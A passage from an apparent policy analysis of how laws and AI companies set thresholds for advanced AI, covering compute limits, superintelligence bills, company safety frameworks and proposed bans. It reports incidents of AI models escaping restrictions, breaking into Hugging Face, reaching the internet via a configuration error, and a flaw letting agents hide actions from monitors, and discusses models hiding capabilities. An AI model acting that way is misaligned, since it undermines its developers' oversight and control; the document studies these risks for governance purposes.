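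These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

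### A worked estimate

The Commission's guidelines offer a simple formula for training compute. It works for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that a model reads. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to then adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

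For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in South Korea and California, but 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the developer would have to notify the Commission.

The guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If the developer used 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed, the same training would take about 66 days. A regulator who knew roughly how many chips a company had and how long they ran could check whether the company's figure was plausible.

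An estimate may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure. In this example, the true total could be anywhere between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would not change the result. For a model closer to the threshold, an error of that size could change the result. A developer might honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25 and should have counted as a systemic risk.

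### What the estimate misses

The formula is usually applied to one long training run on text, but developers do much of the work on recent models after that run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This can take a great deal of compute because the model produces many long attempts. If the developer in the example used another 7 × 10^25 FLOP this way, the total would rise to 1.06 × 10^26, above all three thresholds. The EU guidelines count this compute, even when the developer uses it after release. An outsider who knew only the parameter and token counts would leave it out of their estimate.

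The EU rules are much looser when another company does the extra training. That company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the example. It could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to improve the model's hacking skills without taking on those duties, although the same amount would put a new model above the systemic-risk threshold.

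Distillation creates another gap. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can gain abilities with much less compute than the larger one needed, and the EU count leaves out the compute that trained the larger model. Suppose the small model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model with a trillion parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, generating them adds about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which the developer must count unless the data is public. The total of 8 × 10^24 is still below the EU threshold, even if the larger model took 10^26 FLOP to train.

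None of the thresholds counts the computation a model uses when it answers. A user can let a model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or set a thousand copies to work on one problem. The system may then do things that its developer did not see in testing, even though its training compute has not changed.

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 will take 5 × 10^25 in 2027, below the Korean and Californian thresholds, and about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, below the EU's.

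As budgets grow, a fixed threshold also catches more models that are far from the most advanced. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the July text still has 10^25.

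### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a system trained with at least 10^26 FLOP is "high-performance AI". Its operator may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life.

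A draft safety notice combines the compute threshold with risk-based criteria, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and requires a report within seven days of a serious incident. Both law firms describe duties about risks and incidents in general, not loss of control specifically. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* adds that officials may extend the law's initial grace period.

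California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as evading the control of its developer or user.

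SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A model that escaped but was caught before it hurt anyone would not count under that heading, though a separate heading covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules that found no duty to report near misses. This is a serious omission in a law about catastrophes, because near misses may be the only warning before an irreversible catastrophe.

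New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, but covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Unlike the EU's rules, it explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law.

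### Bills that name superintelligence

Two proposals in the US Congress do name what they are worried about. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all three of the following characteristics, or could easily be modified to have them:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
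2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Most researchers would call the second characteristic AGI, not superintelligence. (The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, which makes the word even less useful as a threshold.)

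The definition is hard to apply to a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Bello cites a METR time horizon of about 17 hours for it, which an official could call a long stretch. Anthropic's lawyers could reply that a time horizon does not measure how long a model works alone, and that software tasks are not an open-ended environment.

The second characteristic doesn't specify which humans or which tasks to use for the comparison. METR's tests are mostly technical, so they are little help in judging whether Mythos matches people at teaching or law.

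Much of the third is easy to satisfy, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" require little. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that names Mythos as the leading example of new models with dangerous cyberattack abilities. A model that can break into computers could plausibly switch off the software that monitors it. Whether this poses an unprecedented risk to humanity is much harder to determine, and the bill's own testing programme is supposed to help answer that question.

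Mythos therefore meets the definition only if the definition is read generously. Newer models would, if anything, fit it more easily. The ambiguity does little harm, because no company's duties depend on the definition. The bill's trigger is again 10^26 operations. A developer above that threshold would have to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and model weights (the learned parameters) on request. A developer that did not comply, or deployed the system anyway, would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence affects only what the programme studies, which includes how likely AI systems are to reach superintelligence and what the government could do about it.

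The bill treats loss of control similarly. Its very broad definition only guides the testers' data collection, so the breadth would mostly waste their time. The same definition would be far more harmful in a law that punished a developer for each incident.

Changing the trigger would be difficult. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. This protects companies from sudden changes but could leave an outdated number in force for years. A generally enthusiastic post on the website of MIRI, a research institute that works on existential risk, mentions only "a handful of small issues" with the bill (MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025)). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after its referral to a committee in September 2025.

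*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, uses its definition as the trigger for a ban. According to their summary, the ban would cover any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition doesn't require autonomy or self-modification, and "a broad range" is presumably less than "most", so several products already on sale might qualify. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

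The summary also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is much closer to the danger and would include a specialised system, but nobody could safely run a test that settled whether an AI meets it. The full bill may be more precise, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted on 3 September that its sponsors had not yet released the text.

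### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Most governments have not gone as far as the EU or South Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China, where the most advanced developers are based. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance and national strategies for four kinds of provision: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating systems, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a provision as missing only after completing a predefined search and showing the results to an outside expert.

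Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions of at least three kinds, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Most of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where vague wording cannot lead to a fine.

Governments have therefore been able to pass binding rules without defining general-purpose AI, let alone AGI. But those rules mostly apply to companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, because existing regulators already supervise them. Nearly four times as many prohibitions concerned what people do with a system as what the system can do. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to evaluate their models. Such rules can punish a bank for using AI unfairly, but they will not do much about a model that escapes from its developer.

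The study, a working paper, leaves out defence and national security, so it may miss some of the rules most relevant to catastrophe. It also classifies compute thresholds as "capability-based", which is too generous because they measure the computation used to train a model, and its capabilities still have to be tested.

### The dispute over compute

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using it as an initial filter to decide which models need closer scrutiny. It suits that role because developers already have to plan their computing, small companies know immediately that they are exempt, and a model cannot lower the figure by appearing less capable than it is. It also leaves little room for legal dispute compared with a phrase like "most domains or tasks".

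Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and points to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. The worked examples in the Commission's guidelines show that a model's size is only loosely related to its training compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, below the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model, while one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23, above the guideline, because it trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

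The think tank ITIF objects for a different reason. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), it calls the Korean threshold a blunt obligation and says it would prefer oversight based on how systems perform. That would be closer to the law's purpose, but a system's performance is unknown before training, and afterwards the government would face all the problems of testing. Bello calls a threshold that nobody can measure "a meaningless concept" and also points out that the EU threshold does not test what a model can do.

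The figure is also less objective than it looks if nobody checks it. The open letter that Uuk summarises criticises the EU for basing its most demanding obligations on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify their compute use and test results. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but reported 9 × 10^24 would avoid the presumption of systemic risk unless someone noticed.

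Hooker's evidence is persuasive against using compute to decide how dangerous a model is, or to declare every model below the threshold safe. It is less persuasive against using compute to decide who must notify the government and test a model, because an unnecessary notification is a very small burden for a large company, while an unnecessary ban could make it lose the product.

### Combining triggers

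Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines several measures. Which models a law covers also depends on whether it joins its conditions with "and" or "or". Suppose a compute threshold catches 80% of dangerous models and a capability test catches 70%, and their errors are independent. A law that requires both conditions will cover 56% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.7), while one that requires either will cover 94% (1 − 0.2 × 0.3). If the threshold also catches 20% of harmless models and the test 10%, requiring both will cover 2% of harmless models and requiring either will cover 28%.

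South Korea's draft notice adds conditions to the threshold, which narrows the group of systems covered. The EU instead lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and lets developers above it argue for an exemption. For a duty to test, the EU's approach makes more sense, because missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one. It works only if officials learn about capable models below the threshold. The EU's independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models, but only if its members know they exist.

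A law can also use different triggers at different stages. A developer could be required to notify the government before training if it plans to use more than a set amount of compute. Tests before release could then determine which safeguards the model needs, although somebody would still have to decide which results indicate danger. A major new tool, a large increase in users or a serious incident could trigger another review.

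The event that starts the duty matters as much as the numerical threshold. The EU's rules for developers generally apply once a model is placed on the market, which can include internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill bans deployment without testing and defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, but its duty to take part in the programme can begin when training starts. Bello cites a September paper by Yoshua Bengio and others warning that systems that automate AI research will first be used inside the companies that develop them. If so, a duty that began only at release would come too late for the self-improving research system in Barrett and Baum's fault tree.

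## Setting thresholds inside companies

A compute threshold applies to a model before anyone knows what it can do. The companies that build the models can test them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties the company's conduct to the results. These frameworks don't require anyone to decide whether a model is an AGI. The company lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, commits to applying certain safeguards once a model reaches a stated level, and names the people who decide.

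### The 2023 survey of good practice

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, reports a survey of experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society. It dates from the spring of 2023, before any of the three companies had published such a framework. Respondents rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the labs should do, and on average they agreed with all 50. Besides the measures already mentioned, 98% at least somewhat supported restrictions on how people may use models, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Respondents from the labs agreed more strongly than the rest. The researchers chose whom to invite and 41 of the 92 did not answer, so the survey is better evidence of consensus among people already working on the problem than across the whole field.

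Companies have since adopted many of these practices, at least on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that recur in their policies, such as testing models at set times, trying hard not to underestimate what the models can do, and arranging internal and external oversight. Outside audits exist in a limited form, such as METR's reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk report. Companies have found it much harder to keep the commitments on METR's list to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

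### AI that automates AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" generally needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

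Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, begins with recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic itself promises much less. Since April, according to the policy's online changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic still decides whether it has reached a threshold.

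The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body reviews it before release. AI that does AI research also requires a reviewed safety case before large-scale use inside the company.

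All three frameworks have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research:

| Company | Threshold | What the company then owes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | "Fully automated AI R&D", shown by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by progress in "1/5th the wall-clock time" it took in 2024, for several months | "Halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
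| Anthropic | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (wording of February 2026, since clarified) | Pursue the goals in its own safety roadmap |
| Google DeepMind | AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could replace a team of its AI researchers at similar cost | Stronger security and a safety case |

The third column of Anthropic's row follows *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the research institute GovAI. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have passed its threshold, while OpenAI would still be short of a fivefold speed-up and could continue. This comparison ignores the companies' different base years. OpenAI's rule is stricter but applies later. If OpenAI waited for three months of fivefold progress before halting, its models would already have advanced as much as they would in 15 months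 at the 2024 pace.

OpenAI's other sign, the superhuman research agent, should appear earlier. But the framework's table of thresholds gives no test for it and, like many definitions of AGI, leaves open which people and tasks to use for the comparison.

Anthropic had to clarify its February text within six weeks. Readers pointed out that it could refer either to the pace at which AI capabilities improve or to the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic explained in April that it meant the pace of improvement. The difference is large. Suppose a project takes a year, with half spent on people's work and half on waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI doubles how fast people work, the project takes nine months, so progress is only a third faster.

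### A threshold that no single model crosses

Anthropic had struggled to apply an earlier version of this threshold, which concerned AI able to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy with the new threshold.

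In November Anthropic announced that it had met the new threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's amended prospectus, dated 10 November, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says the model does not meet the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain".

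As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other about where the company's research is heading. A company that only tests each model before release could therefore miss a speed-up in its research as a whole. Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting until a particular model failed a test, but a judgement based on expectations is very hard for an outsider to check.

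On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The threshold, as GovAI describes it, would not have required this pause. Amodei's accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and proposes principles for legislation.

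### Misalignment and autonomy

The companies differ more on misalignment. Anthropic has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage", covering models that could do serious damage by working against the people who rely on them. Once it reaches this threshold, Anthropic must describe the models' capabilities and how it monitors the models, according to GovAI, but it does not have to stop. Google DeepMind's levels cover a model that understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

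OpenAI sets no High or Critical threshold for misalignment or autonomy. Its framework treats several of the relevant abilities as "research categories", which OpenAI studies further before deciding whether to track them. One category is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, another is the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown" and acquire resources, and a third covers deception and sabotage of safeguards. These categories can still create requirements. For example, OpenAI must write a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model has reached High in a tracked category and can also act alone for long periods.

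The reason is that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm from it is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and only if OpenAI can measure the capability. Requiring measurement is sensible for a rule that depends on tests, but it leaves out the dangers that are hardest to test for, including a model that hides what it can do. OpenAI's framework does at least suggest handling that problem by assuming the worst plausible score.

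The law seems to have filled part of this gap. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. The new framework covers loss of control, which the older one does not track as a separate category, but it is narrower in applying mainly to models OpenAI has released. OpenAI says it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight.

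### Anthropic's line for chemical and biological weapons

One of Anthropic's thresholds shows how a company can change a rule after a model appears to reach it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially strengthen the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". By the spring of 2026, the threshold was a model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy chemical or biological weapons, as Bello recounts. In April Anthropic acknowledged that its new model already met this threshold "under a very literal reading", but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture.

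On 26 May Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, compares the two versions. The earlier threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification and said it was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

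That reason is plausible. A model that summarises a month's worth of scientific papers in an afternoon might "significantly help" a team of experts without giving them any ability they lacked. If the threshold covered every such model, it would no longer separate ordinary research tools from models that make new kinds of attack possible.

But the change also raised the threshold just after a model had reached it. The French non-profit CeSIA, which Bello quotes, concludes that a safety floor each laboratory can move on its own "isn't a floor". This criticism holds even if Anthropic was right about the model. A company that only wanted to escape an inconvenient duty could have made the same change and given the same explanation, and outsiders would have struggled to tell the difference.

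Changing the wording of its thresholds may not have spared Anthropic much. According to GovAI, the company promises to maintain at least its "ASL-3" protections at its chemical and biological thresholds. These include filters on what the model will answer, limits on access, and security controls. Reaching the threshold would not have obliged Anthropic to stop developing or selling the model. The company could have answered most of the criticism by applying the old wording to the model that prompted the change and the new wording only to later ones.

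### OpenAI's framework under strain

OpenAI had never paused development over safety before the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In July, during a test, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its capabilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

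OpenAI's measures were more limited. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI also introduced a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

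This was probably consistent with the letter of the framework, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified what a Critical standard requires. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Meeting OpenAI's highest threshold had led to a delay and stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released Astra two days after the confirmation.

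OpenAI had meanwhile decided that the framework was out of date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) says that the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

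In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had examined OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected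 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

During the pause, OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

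None of the three tracked categories specifically covers persistence or disobedience. OpenAI stopped training because of an incident, and withheld the release because of a judgement about the model's behaviour. Both decisions went beyond what its listed thresholds required, at a real commercial cost. But nobody outside the company could have used the thresholds to predict either decision, or to insist on it if OpenAI had chosen otherwise.

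### Safety cases

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI proposed a different approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Under a safety case, a company may proceed only if it can argue from evidence that doing so is safe enough. Unclear evidence therefore counts against proceeding, whereas under a capability threshold the company may carry on unless tests show that the model has reached the threshold. A safety case for a training run might have to show that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. None of this requires a definition of AGI or even an exact measure of what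 the model can do.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By November it had put some of the approach into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could test these measures. But OpenAI currently decides whether its own argument is good enough, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that a long, detailed argument can still have weak parts.

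### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, executives of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord is separate from the executive order on the term "Super Intelligence", which President Trump signed the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

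The accord is only "morally binding", so a company that broke its word might lose its reputation or the government's goodwill but would not face a fine. Görgen noted that the accord also relies on the companies' own boards for audits. It therefore adds little compliance checking to the companies' own frameworks, in which a board committee or a trust already has a similar role.

### Speed and conflict of interest

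The best argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that they can revise them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while the EU's compute threshold has not changed since 2023. Some revisions were plain improvements, such as the clearer definition of faster AI progress. Companies also learn of their own incidents first, and no legislature could have responded to the September escape as quickly as OpenAI did.

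But the companies profit from the models their thresholds might stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for stock market listings, which gives them a further reason to keep releasing products. Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the promise in February, arguing that pausing while less careful rivals moved ahead "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

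The reasoning is coherent, since a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But it could justify continuing at almost any level of danger as long as some competitor looked worse, and every competitor can use the same excuse. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org, reported OpenAI's similar argument that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed limits, but its proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

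Company thresholds are therefore more useful as a source of tests and wording for a law than as a replacement for one. A law could let companies keep revising their thresholds but stop them from using a revision to excuse a model that has already reached one. California's SB 53 goes part of the way. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Securities law offers another partial check, because Anthropic announced its November decision in a prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements there. People who might be harmed by the model but own no shares have no such claim.

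## Choosing the duty: proposals to prohibit or halt

The companies' own frameworks generally let development continue once safeguards are in place. Some researchers and campaigners would instead impose a duty not to build the system at all. Their proposals still have to specify what is forbidden. A ban can define the forbidden system, usually superintelligence, or it can forbid a precursor that developers need to get there, such as a huge training run or an AI that improves other AI.

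### The argument for waiting

The case for a ban runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has a proven method of controlling an AI much more capable than people.
2. If such a system escaped control, people might never regain it, so there would be no second attempt.
3. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce such a system.
4. Developers should therefore stop well short of it, and wait until somebody has shown that people can control it.

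The claim about control has the most support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers or more, and nobody can set them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers have also failed at easier problems, such as stopping their models from lying to users. Britain's AI Security Institute gave a similar warning in November.

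Irreversibility is harder to establish. It is plausible for a machine that can outwit everyone trying to stop it, but much less so for the AI agents of 2026, because people noticed their escapes and ended them. The argument therefore also relies on the claim that developers cannot predict exactly where the danger begins. If they could, they could safely develop AI up to that point.

An alternative to waiting is to proceed gradually and use each generation of AI to help control the next. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. This doesn't show that the gradual approach would fail, but the argument for waiting holds even if the approach is only unreliable, because a failure could mean extinction.

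The weakest part of the argument is waiting for proof. Researchers cannot test a control method on a superintelligence that nobody may build, and success with weaker models might not carry over. A ban that demanded certainty could therefore last forever. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* concludes more mildly that humanity should at least be "building the brakes", so that it can stop if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Someone who doubts the case for an immediate halt could still accept this conclusion.

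### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest proposal is a one-sentence statement from 2025, supported by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders. A draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quotes it. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

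This sentence supplies two of the five parts of a framework, the duty and the system covered. It leaves open when a company's work counts as developing superintelligence, who would check, and what would follow a breach. Petitions normally omit such details, which lets people who disagree about them sign.

The conditions for lifting the ban are more specific than the ban itself, but still open to dispute. If nine in ten experts thought a design was safe and the tenth expected it to kill everyone, some people would call that a broad consensus and others would strongly object. Lifting the ban also requires public support, so it could stay in place for reasons other than safety. Voters could reject a perfectly controllable superintelligence because it would take their jobs.

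### Aguirre's caps and tiers

*Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, or running one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, until countries agreed to raise the limits. Below these limits, the rules would depend on how many of Aguirre's three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree.

| Tier | System | Required before training | Required before release |
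|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limited risk, a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
| 4 | Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

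Although the essay argues against building AGI, the table prohibits only the top tier outright. An AGI below the caps is legal if its developer can guarantee that the risk is small. Nobody can do that yet, so for now the rule effectively bans releasing AGI. But a company would need only an approved plan to train one, and someone could then steal it or use it inside the company. Aguirre warns elsewhere in the essay that building systems first and judging their safety afterwards is "a dangerous road".

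The caps limit running speed, which covers the computation a model uses when it answers, and they count a larger model's training toward the total of any model trained on its outputs. Compute thresholds in existing law tend to miss both. The limits are high, though, and no model had reached 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre wrote in early 2025. He calls compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". A vast but harmless weather model could exceed the cap, while a small model expert in virology would stay far below it. Aguirre suggests putting especially risky specialized models, such as the virology model, in a higher tier.

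Aguirre would also make developers of tier 3 systems strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Liability would be "joint and several", meaning a victim could sue any of the companies involved for the whole loss. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe. Aguirre hopes this would persuade companies not to build full AGI, but he admits that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters such as extinction, after which nobody could sue.

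### MIRI's draft treaty

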